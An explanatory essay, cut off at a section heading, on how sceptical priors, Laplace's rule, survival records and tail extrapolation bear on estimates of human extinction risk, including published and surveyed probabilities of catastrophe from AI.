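# Sceptical priors and the probability of unprecedented catastrophes

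## What a sceptical prior is, and how far estimates of extinction risk differ

Humans have never gone extinct, so no one can estimate the probability of extinction by counting past cases. Philosophers, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and forecasters have estimated it anyway, and their estimates differ enormously. A sceptical prior, one tool for assessing such estimates, is a deliberately low starting probability for a strong claim, which only strong evidence can raise far. Some people use it to argue that the risk of extinction, especially from AI, is negligible. Others reply that a very low estimate can be just as overconfident as a very high one.

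### The published figures

The Australian philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known set of estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). They are his own probabilities of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which includes extinction as well as a collapse or a dystopia from which humanity never recovers.

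| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All existential risk, including causes not listed here | 1 in 6 |

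Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI, meaning roughly AI systems that pursue goals people do not share, at 1 in 10. That is 100,000 times his estimate for asteroids and more than half of his total. He warned that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a blog post about his table of estimates, describes even that margin as surprisingly narrow for such a subject. It adds that an estimate as high as 1 in 10 leaves little room for the true value to be higher, though it could be orders of magnitude lower. Ord also does not say whether his AI estimate includes, for instance, people deliberately misusing an AI that obeys them.

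AI researchers have answered a similar question in much larger numbers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. In the survey, conducted in autumn 2023, they asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures.

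Other respondents saw different wordings. With a limit of 100 years, the median stayed at 5% and the mean was 14.4%. When the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 19.4%. Yet extinction through loss of control is only one form of extinction through AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than the broader event. No respondent saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording probably affected the answers. Grace and colleagues concede that such effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also cite a related study with a larger effect, in which college graduates gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart depending on how the researchers asked the question.

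Other reasons for caution are that only 15% of the people contacted took part, and that AI researchers are not necessarily skilled forecasters. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.) In the larger survey, respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities, perhaps because they had learned something or because worried people think about it more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from the harm AI already does, but this is an objection to the question's priority and doesn't affect the probability of catastrophe.

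Individual estimates vary much more than the survey's averages. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects several recent estimates from people who have worked at the leading AI companies, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two others, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei.

| Who | Figure | What it is a probability of | Period or condition |
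|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Carrier, historian | below 10⁻²⁰ | involuntary extinction | given one kind of badly made AI |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | below 0.01% | catastrophe from AI | none stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | none stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | extinction | within ten years |
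| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | none stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | extinction | if superintelligence is built |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (as reported) | extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | above 95% | catastrophe from AI | none stated |

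Carrier's figure of one in a hundred billion billion (10⁻²⁰) comes from a written interview. It is his estimate of the chance of extinction from an AI that turns out to have more power than its makers thought but that, on his description, people would quickly bring under control. That assumption accounts for much of the improbability. For an AI able to stop people taking its power away, he put the chance of extinction at between 33% and 67%, but he put the chance of such an AI ever arising below 10⁻²⁰. He also gave a probability of more than 90% that *Homo sapiens* will end voluntarily, with people choosing to turn themselves into something else.

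### Different events, different periods

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that much of the spread in estimates, which run from effectively zero to near certainty, comes from people answering different questions. Strictly, extinction means no survivors, although some surveys count any outcome with fewer than 5,000. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and includes extinction. A global catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of people within five years. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but quite possibly not an existential one, whereas permanent rule by machines might be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

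Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than existential catastrophe as a whole, and it can be much less probable. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous researcher who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) estimates a 25% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and an 85% chance of permanent disempowerment.

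The period an estimate covers matters as much. Ord's 1 in 10 is for a century, while Hubinger's "above 10%" is for a decade. If the risk were the same every year, 10% in a century would be about 1% in a decade, and 10% in a decade would be about 65% in a century. The risk from a fast-changing technology is unlikely to stay constant, so this conversion is only a rough guide, but it suggests the two estimates differ by a factor of ten or so.

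People may also adjust their estimates to account for what others think. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowered his estimate to 10–20% after considering others' views.

### Prior, posterior and Bayes factor

These numbers are degrees of belief, not frequencies like the "one in six" for a die. A person who gives extinction a 5% probability is as confident of it as of drawing the one marked ball from a bag of twenty. Such a belief can be more or less reasonable, but a single event cannot show it to be right or wrong. A commenter on the post about Ord's table suggests checking whether a forecaster's probabilities match outcomes on other questions, and hoping that the skill carries over. Forecasting tournaments attempt something similar.

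A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before taking a particular body of evidence or argument into account. The posterior is the probability afterwards, and it can serve as the prior for whatever evidence comes next. The step from one to the other is easiest in odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial:

odds = p / (1 − p)

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

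The Bayes factor is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a factor of 1 leaves the claim's probability unchanged. If a warning sign had a 90% chance of appearing when a catastrophe was coming and a 0.9% chance when none was, its factor would be 100.

Suppose someone starts at a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is odds of 1 to 9,999. Raising it to 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 9,999/99, or 101. Raising it to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, takes a factor of 9,999/9, or 1,111. Starting from 1 in 1,000,000, the same two targets need factors of about 10,101 and 111,111. The factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so two pieces with a factor of 10 each would raise 1 in 10,000 to almost 1%, but a second piece that only repeats the first adds nothing.

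*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives an example of a smaller update. It reports a survey of a Harvard audience before and after an hour's talk and discussion in which Soares, who leads a research institute that warns of extinction, made his case. The survey asked how likely extinction or severe disempowerment would be if AI companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from about 50% to about 70%. The odds therefore rose from 1 to about 2.3, so a person who moved that far treated the hour as evidence with a Bayes factor of about 2.3. Whether the hour justified even that update depends on how likely such persuasive arguments would be in a world where AI was safe. The audience was also self-selected, which limits how far its 50% can be compared with the researchers' 5%.

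### Two uses of a low starting point

People use "sceptical prior" in two senses when they discuss extinction. The first is a low default probability for a strong claim. For example, "AI will probably kill everyone" might start at 1 in 10,000 because bold claims of this kind seldom come true, and raising it to 10% would require evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 1,111. The philosopher David Thorstad defends low defaults for claims of this sort. The dispute is over where the default comes from and how strong the evidence is.

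The other use concerns somebody's estimate. Here the sceptic treats a published figure as a noisy measurement and moves it towards the prior, further the noisier it is. Statisticians call this shrinkage. A simple version averages the two on a logarithmic scale:

log(result) = w × log(estimate) + (1 − w) × log(prior)

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the estimate has earned. Take an estimate of 1 in 10 and a prior of 1 in 10,000. With w at 0.9 the result is about 5%. With equal weights it is about 0.3%, or 1 in 316. So the same low prior can matter a little or a great deal, depending on how much trust the estimate deserves. And although sceptics reach for shrinkage to bring alarming numbers down, it works in both directions: that same prior would pull Carrier's 10⁻²⁰ *up*, and by a very long way.

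### Extreme at both ends

Measured in odds, an estimate of 0.01% is more extreme than one of 95%, though it may sound more cautious. Yudkowsky's lower bound of 95% is 19 to 1 in favour of extinction, and the median AI researcher's answer of 5% is 19 to 1 against, so the two are equally far from an even chance. LeCun's 0.01% is about 10,000 to 1 against. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a range for catastrophe that goes up to 99.999999%, or about 100 million to 1 in favour. Anyone who puts the probability of extinction below 10⁻²⁰ is claiming a probability of survival that begins with twenty nines, and needs grounds for ruling out nearly every way of being mistaken.

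A very low estimate can be well supported, as with Ord's 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids, which rests on a good deal of relevant evidence and fairly well-established models. Low estimates are harder to assess when there is no comparable record. In the online dialogue *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, two people debate one such estimate, that of superforecasters who put extinction from AI well under 1%. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. One participant asks whether they began with a very low prior or learned something that lowered their estimates. The same participant accepts that very low figures can be sound, but only if the reasoning is good and omits nothing important. The other replies that superforecasters are better than almost anyone at turning loose considerations into numbers, and sees nothing suspicious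 in low figures for several different dangers.

### Three broad answers

One response is to treat the risk of extinction as negligible until someone shows otherwise. Klainerman, a mathematician, calls fears of extinction widely exaggerated and puts the burden of proof on those who predict runaway self-improvement in AI. He thinks they have yet to explain how it would produce new concepts, but he gives no probability himself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider family of views that reach the same conclusion, which it calls the replacement doctrine. Its adherents expect AI to take over much of human work, for better or worse, without causing extinction.

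Another response is that no number is justified. Nielsen (2026), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, thinks the danger is serious but calls the idea of a "probability of doom" badly misleading. He argues that the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make, some of which would make disaster almost inevitable and others extremely unlikely. He complains of hearing people at AI companies quote their figures fatalistically, as if their own decisions did not affect the outcome.

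The remaining answer is that the risk is non-negligible or high. Non-negligible here means large enough to affect a decision, so the threshold depends on the decision. A chance of 1 in 1,000 might reasonably change a government's plans but not a family's. Ord, at 1 in 10, and Yudkowsky, at more than 95%, both give this answer. So does the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2023 he gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance of extinction as a result of building it. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

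## Setting a prior from a record in which the event never happened

The natural way to set a starting probability such as 1 in 10,000 is to look at the past. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, and has not died out in any of them. The risk of extinction can't be zero, even though dividing zero extinctions by 2,000 centuries gives that result. By the same reasoning, a person who had seen the sun rise three times could be certain of seeing it rise a fourth time. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who posed the problem about the sun, proposed a better way to estimate such probabilities.

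### Laplace's rule and two alternatives

Treat each century as a trial, with the same unknown probability p that humanity dies out in it. Before looking at the record, Laplace's method gives every value of p between 0 and 1 the same weight, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the event has occurred s times in n trials, each value of p fits that record in proportion to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). The probability for the next trial is the average of p, weighted by fit:

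∫ p × p^s (1 − p)^(n − s) dp ÷ ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n − s) dp = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. When the event has never occurred, s is 0. The first integral is then 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the second is 1/(n + 1), so their ratio is 1/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (a 2021 report on when human-level AI might arrive), describes it as ordinary counting with two "virtual" trials added at the start, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't.

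The Jeffreys prior, an alternative to the uniform prior, puts more weight on values of p close to 0 and 1, on the view that many things are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. Using it is equivalent to adding half a virtual event and half a virtual non-event to the record, so the formula becomes (s + ½)/(n + 1), or 1/(2n + 2) if the event has never happened.

The rule of three uses no prior. It gives an upper bound on p, above which a record with no events would be surprising. The probability of no event in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/n at 95% confidence. The best estimate of p may be far lower.

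| Method | Formula when the event has never occurred | Risk per century after 2,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1/(n + 2) | 1 in 2,002, about 0.05% |
| Jeffreys | 1/(2n + 2) | 1 in 4,002, about 0.025% |
| Rule of three | at most 3/n | at most 0.15% |

The three figures are within a factor of six of one another, which makes the method look sturdier than it is.

### Where the rule breaks

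With no trials, n is 0, and both Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys version give a probability of 1/2. Davidson shows how badly this works for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Researchers set out to build it in 1956. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule would have given them a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The Jeffreys version would have given 82% within ten years. Anyone who knows how ambitious research projects usually go would have started with a much lower probability.

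The early figures also depend on the length chosen for a trial. Laplace's 91% becomes 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month, though nothing about the project has changed. Replying to comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson accepts that trial length eventually stops mattering, but only after so many failures that, according to the rule, success should almost certainly have come already.

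These faults are easier to see when the record is short. After n trials without the event, the chance of at least one event in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1), because the survival probabilities (n + 1)/(n + 2), (n + 2)/(n + 3) and so on cancel when multiplied. People have had nuclear weapons for about 80 years. If each year is a trial, the chance that the weapons cause extinction in the next 80 years is 80/161, or about 50%. Treating the whole 80 years as a single trial gives a third, and using the Jeffreys prior with yearly trials gives about 29%.

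Yet applying the same rule to the record of 2,000 centuries gives about 0.04% for extinction from *any* cause over those same 80 years. Extinction by nuclear weapons can't be a thousand times more probable than extinction as a whole. The rule also doesn't take into account what a nuclear weapon is, so it would give the same 50% for extinction by microwave ovens, which date from the 1940s too.

### What Davidson's repair does

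Davidson keeps the updating and replaces the starting point. In his framework a person chooses the probability of success on the first trial, written 1/N, using common sense and whatever reference classes seem relevant. The person also chooses the number of virtual successes, v, which controls how quickly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. After n failures the probability for the next trial is:

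1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1, and the Jeffreys prior is the same except that v is ½. The two remaining choices are when to start counting and what to count as a trial. How time is divided into trials has little effect on the estimate if the forecaster fixes the probability over a period, say 10% in the first 20 years, and works back to the first-trial probability that produces it.

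Davidson built this for AGI, but nothing in the arithmetic is special to it. Here it is for extinction by nuclear weapons, with v at 1 and a year as the trial:

| Probability in the first year | Annual probability after 80 years without extinction | Chance over the next 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 82 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 180 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,080 | 6.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,080 | 0.8% |

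In the bottom row, eight decades of survival lower an initial annual estimate of 1 in 10,000 by less than 1%. They lower an initial estimate of 1 in 100 by less than half. The framework therefore removes an absurd answer, but when the record is short, the final estimate is roughly the same as the initial one.

For AGI, Davidson put the first-trial probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate, but he calls all the arguments behind it fairly weak. He looked at 11 large scientific and technological achievements, which had taken a median of 75 years. He also used notable mathematical conjectures, where an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year, though that figure predates AI's recent run of proofs. Reviewers proposed quite different comparisons, such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon. A commenter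 on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the framework, denies that a "first trial" is defined clearly enough to have a sensible probability.

That last complaint seems too strong, since people have to start somewhere and Davidson's method at least makes them write down where they started. But comparable cases are harder to find for extinction than for AGI, because many research projects have been finished while no known technology has wiped out its inventors. Anyone who wants a figure must use looser comparisons, such as smaller disasters.

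### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

For natural hazards, the record is much more useful. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humanity has survived to put an upper bound on the risk from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has thought of. Adding up the risks from known hazards, such as asteroids and volcanoes, would leave out the unknown ones.

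They assume a constant extinction rate μ per year, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species reasonably well. The probability of surviving t years is then e^(−μt). A high rate makes long survival improbable, so the observed survival is evidence against it. They compare the probability of survival at each rate with the probability at a negligible rate of 1 in 100 million per year, and find the rates at which survival becomes ten, a hundred or a million times less likely.

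The estimate depends on when the record starts. Anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old. Some from Morocco are about 315,000 years old, though their skulls may be more primitive. The genus *Homo* goes back about 2 million years.

| Start of the record | Annual rate that makes survival 10 times less likely | Annual rate that makes it a million times less likely |
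|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years ago | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years ago | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years ago | 1 in 870,000 | about 1 in 140,000 |

A rate of 1 in 14,000 a year is about 0.7% a century, and 1 in 87,000 is a little over 0.1%. The rule of three uses the same calculation but sets the bound at the rate that makes the survival record 20 times less likely than a negligible rate would, so its 0.15% falls between them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard the 1 in 14,000 bound as nearly certain. In Bayesian terms, 200,000 years of survival favours a negligible rate over one that high by a factor of a million, and few people would hold a prior strong enough to outweigh that.

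They then checked the bound against other evidence. Typical estimates for mammals run up to 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or a yearly chance of about 1 in 560,000 for any one species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the median for species on the human branch, after correcting for gaps in the fossils, is about 970,000. Asteroids 5 km or more across strike about once in 6 million years. Large volcanic eruptions are the one awkward case. By one recent estimate they occur every 17,000 years, which is slightly less often than the 1 in 14,000 bound allows for extinctions, but about five times as often as the less cautious bound of 1 in 87,000 allows. Most such eruptions plainly don't cause extinction, though. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the worst eruption of the last 2 million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

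All this holds for hazards that have stayed constant or shrunk, but not for new technologies. Suppose nuclear weapons have carried a 0.1% chance of extinction in every year since 1945. The probability of surviving 80 such years is about 92%, so our survival is evidence against the supposition by a factor of only 1.08. The 199,920 years before that add no evidence either way, because nuclear weapons could not have caused extinction before they existed. With 80 years of data, the rule of three can exclude only annual risks above 3.75%, and an annual risk of 3.75% would mean about a 95% chance of extinction over the next 80 years. For a technology that nobody has built yet, there are no years of data, so the rule gives no upper bound on the risk.

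Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make the same point with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If we suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the low end of Kennedy's range makes the risk that year about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on all natural risk. The bound still constrains claims about natural risks that human activity has changed. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending humanity must also claim that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made it at least 14 times more dangerous.

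### MacAskill, Ord and the most influential time

Two philosophers who know each other's work well once set priors on whether the present is the most influential time in history, the "hinge" on which the rest of the future turns. The present could be the hinge if, for instance, humanity is about to go extinct or to fix its values permanently. The two philosophers applied different rules to what looked like the same question, and their priors differed by a factor of thousands.

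MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, treated the present century as a random draw from all the centuries of civilisation. If there are n centuries, the prior that this one is the most influential is 1/n. As a rough illustration, he assumed a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, which gives an expected million centuries and a prior of 1 in a million. Restricting the draw to the first tenth of history raised the prior to 1 in 100,000. He then asked how often people have had seemingly good evidence that they lived at the most influential time. If they had it in one of the last hundred centuries, today's evidence has a Bayes factor of at most about 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to 1 in 1,000. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) considers individual people instead of centuries. The prior chance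 of being among the million most influential people out of a hundred trillion is 1 in 100 million, and it is far lower if many more people will live.

Ord replied beneath the 2019 post. He agreed that the evidence probably couldn't overcome a prior as low as MacAskill's, but thought the prior should be higher. He argued that because extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, the prior should be higher for early centuries and fall over time. Laplace's rule gives a prior that falls in this way, and after 2,000 centuries it gives about 1 in 2,000 for the next. Ord prefers the Jeffreys version, which gives 1 in 4,000. He also prefers to measure history in lives rather than centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so by this measure the coming century is roughly a twentieth of history so far, and the prior rises to 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with Jeffreys.

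The table applies MacAskill's factor of 100 to each starting point.

| Rule | Prior | After evidence with a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over a million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Uniform over the first tenth of them | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Jeffreys, counting centuries | 1 in 4,000 | 2.4% |
| Laplace, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 4.8% |
| Jeffreys, counting lives | 1 in 40 | 72% |
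| Laplace, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 84% |

The same evidence leaves one person dismissing the idea and another fairly confident of it. (MacAskill's own posterior, allowing for other considerations, was between 0.1% and 1%, which he called very made-up.)

MacAskill raised several objections to Ord's rule, saying he felt that "a rabbit is being pulled out of a hat". The first person who ever lived would have to give themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest human of all time, even if they knew that billions would follow. If there will be exactly three people, one of them must be the most influential, so the probabilities should sum to 1, but under the rule they sum to ¾. The result also depends on whether counting starts with the information age, the industrial revolution, the first humans or the first mammals. Finally, the rule gives the same probability to "values lock in this century"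 and "fascist values lock in this century", though the second is only one way for the first to come true.

Ord conceded some of this. He wouldn't use the rule for strength or humour, only for events that can happen once and block what comes after. To deal with the start date and the overlapping hypotheses, he suggested estimating, for each kind of event, the stretch of time in which it has an even chance of happening, and using Laplace's rule only to adjust for the periods since then in which it hasn't happened. His suggestion is very nearly Davidson's framework, in which a first-trial probability of 1/N (with v at 1) means an even chance within N − 1 trials. It also has the same weakness, because someone has to supply the stretch of time.

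Ord seems right on the point that matters most for extinction, which is that a tiny prior on being at the hinge of an enormous future gives no reason, by itself, for a tiny prior on extinction. MacAskill himself observed that he and Ord were assigning priors to different propositions. MacAskill's proposition is about being the most influential out of a vast number of people or centuries to come, so it takes the long future as given. Ord noted that a tiny prior on it is compatible with a 50% chance of extinction in the next hundred years, since a civilisation can have a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years and an even chance of not lasting one more century. Mogensen (2023), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, also criticises MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous in ways that matter.

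People who agree on the method can still reach very different estimates. In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) estimated the chance that a civilisation like ours survives its early dangers and grows a billion times larger. They assumed that each of us should reason as a random pick from all the people in the universe, which makes our early position evidence that most civilisations die out early. In two of their cases, half of all civilisations survive each danger and the expected number of dangers is about three. The chance of long survival is about 2% in the case where the probability of facing many more dangers falls off quickly, and about 4 in a million where it falls off more slowly.

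### Whether survival biases the record

Another worry about any clean record of survival is that only survivors can read it. Some possible pasts would have left nobody alive to observe them. Philosophers call these the "anthropic shadow", and some think it makes the past look safer than it was.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that nobody can infer from the Earth's 4-billion-year run of life that we are safe from disasters that would destroy the whole planet, because observers will always find themselves on a planet that has lasted. Even if something sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years, the few observers who existed would see an unbroken history.

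Tegmark and Bostrom use the Earth's formation date to limit how frequent sterilising disasters could be, since observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late for a habitable planet. If sterilising disasters were frequent, very few late planets would still have life on them, and nearly all observers would live on early ones. Tegmark and Bostrom took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between disasters. For small τ, a formation date as late as the Earth's becomes very improbable. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years, or roughly that such disasters happen at most once per 10⁹ years.

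The bound covers a man-made risk only when the technology repeats something nature has long been doing. For example, some people feared that particle accelerators might set off a chain reaction that destroyed the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom use an estimate that cosmic rays cause similar collisions at least a thousand times as often, and so put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²) a year. The bound doesn't cover nuclear war or engineered germs, which have no natural equivalent.

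Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, tried to measure the bias with a toy model. In it, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of striking in some period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, the catastrophe would strike 500, and 50 of those populations would survive. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only 50, about 9%, would have a catastrophe in their past. The true risk was 50%, so Ćirković says that survivors who judged the risk from their past would be overconfident by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, the factor would be infinite.

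Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that such a bias exists. He grants that survivors see fewer past catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel.

Ćirković's example can't settle the matter as it stands, because it takes the true risk as known, and people consult the record when they *don't* know it. So suppose the risk in each period is either 50% ("common") or 10% ("rare"), with even odds between the two, and the chance of surviving a catastrophe is still 10%. Take 1,000 planets of each type:

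| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 500 | 900 |
| Catastrophe, with survivors | 50 | 10 |
| Catastrophe, no survivors | 450 | 90 |
| Planets with observers | 550 | 910 |

Suppose people look back and find no catastrophe. Someone worried about the shadow takes their existence as given and considers only how probable a clean record is. Among planets with observers, 500 in 550 of the common type have a clean record (91%), as do 900 in 910 of the rare type (99%). The Bayes factor in favour of "rare" is therefore only 1.09, and the probability of "common" falls from 50% to 48%.

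Thomas would count their survival as well. Survival is 910/550, or 1.65, times as likely if catastrophes are rare. Multiplying this by the 1.09 from the quiet record gives 1.8, and the probability of "common" falls to 36%. Someone who had never heard of the anthropic shadow would get the same factor by dividing the chances of a quiet period, 90% by 50%. The two calculations also agree if the people find a catastrophe in their past. Taking survival as given, that record favours "common" by a factor of 8.3. Multiplying by 550/910, or 0.6, to account for survival gives 5, which is 50% divided by 10%.

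The dispute is over whether survival counts as evidence. One argument against counting it is that nobody could have observed the opposite. Thomas replies that what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had other evidence. This is persuasive for a single planet whose survival was in doubt. It is less clear if the whole universe is of one type or the other, because observers would then exist somewhere in either case. Philosophers disagree about whether having more observers makes a universe more probable, and Gerig and colleagues could not agree on it among themselves.

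The anthropic shadow, if real, has only a modest effect on the bounds from the human record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by supposing that early humans had to take some further step, such as acquiring language or science, before anyone could study the past. If that step comes by chance, even a very slow one weakens the bounds by less than a factor of two, so that 1 in 87,000 becomes about 1 in 53,000. The effect is small because, when extinction is frequent, the few populations that take the step before dying out must take it quickly. They would therefore look back on a short history rather than one of 200,000 years.

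The protection fails if the step needs a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, because everyone who reached it would then see a long history, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed timetable is implausible. Modern behaviour, including symbolic art and fine blades, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some communities in Africa showed signs of it as early as 164,000 years ago.

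## Extrapolating from smaller disasters and from similar cases

Humanity's long survival puts a useful limit on the probability of natural catastrophes but almost none on that of new ones. Smaller disasters provide more data. No war has wiped out humanity, but people have fought hundreds of wars, and forecasters can look for a pattern in the death tolls and extend it to a war that kills everyone. Advanced AI has few smaller disasters to extrapolate from, so forecasters look for similar past events and count how often those ended badly.

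### Asteroids, where the method works

Statisticians call the rare, extreme end of a distribution its tail. Extrapolating a tail takes three steps:

1. Collect the sizes of past events and work out how often each size occurs.
2. Fit a curve that gives the rate of events above any chosen size.
3. Extend the curve to a size nobody has observed, and read off the rate.

For asteroids the usual curve is a power law:

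R(>D) = R₀ × (D / D₀)^(−b)

Here R₀ is the known rate of impacts by objects wider than D₀, and the slope b sets how quickly impacts become rarer as objects get wider. Impacts by objects ten times as wide are 10^b times as rare.

Satellite records of fireballs suggest that an object about 10 m wide reaches the Earth roughly once in 10 years, according to *NEOMOD 2* (2023), a model of near-Earth asteroids. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (Cheng and Scolnic, 2026) gives a slope of 2.7 for such records. An asteroid 1 km wide, which could cause a global catastrophe, is 100 times as wide, so it would be 100^2.7, or about 250,000, times as rare and would strike about every 2.5 million years. With a slope of 2.354, which other astronomers have proposed, it would strike about every 510,000 years. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011) gives an interval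 of about 700,000 years, based on estimates of how many asteroids of each size exist. Both extrapolations are within a factor of four of that figure, which is a small error for this subject.

Extrapolation works for asteroids because gravity affects the orbits of small and large ones in the same way, and because astronomers can find the large ones before they hit anything. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated 5 million orbits over 150 years and found three that struck the Earth, a rate of 4 in a billion per asteroid per year. Telescopes had found about 10,500 asteroids over 140 m wide, probably 46% of the total, which implies about 22,800 asteroids of that size and one impact roughly every 11,000 years. This estimate is rough because it rests on three simulated hits, but all the earlier estimates that Nugent and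 colleagues list, going back to 1941, are within a factor of ten of it. They infer that the undiscovered asteroids are "known unknowns", with orbits much like those of the asteroids already found.

Even so, the line isn't perfectly straight. *The size distribution of Near Earth Objects larger than 10 meters* (2017) describes a dip at around 100–200 m, perhaps because loose piles of rubble give way to solid rock at that size. A straight line may overstate the number of mid-sized asteroids by a factor of three. Cheng and Scolnic found bigger discrepancies. Fireball records imply 2 to 21 times as many 10-metre impacts on the Earth as their model of asteroid orbits predicts. Their estimates for the Moon disagree with one another by a factor of 100, mostly because they had to extrapolate some records from objects centimetres wide to 10 m.

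Estimating the probability of extinction from the rate of impacts requires models of how a very large impact would affect the climate and food supply. These models remain untested because nobody has observed such an impact.

### War deaths and the shape of the curve

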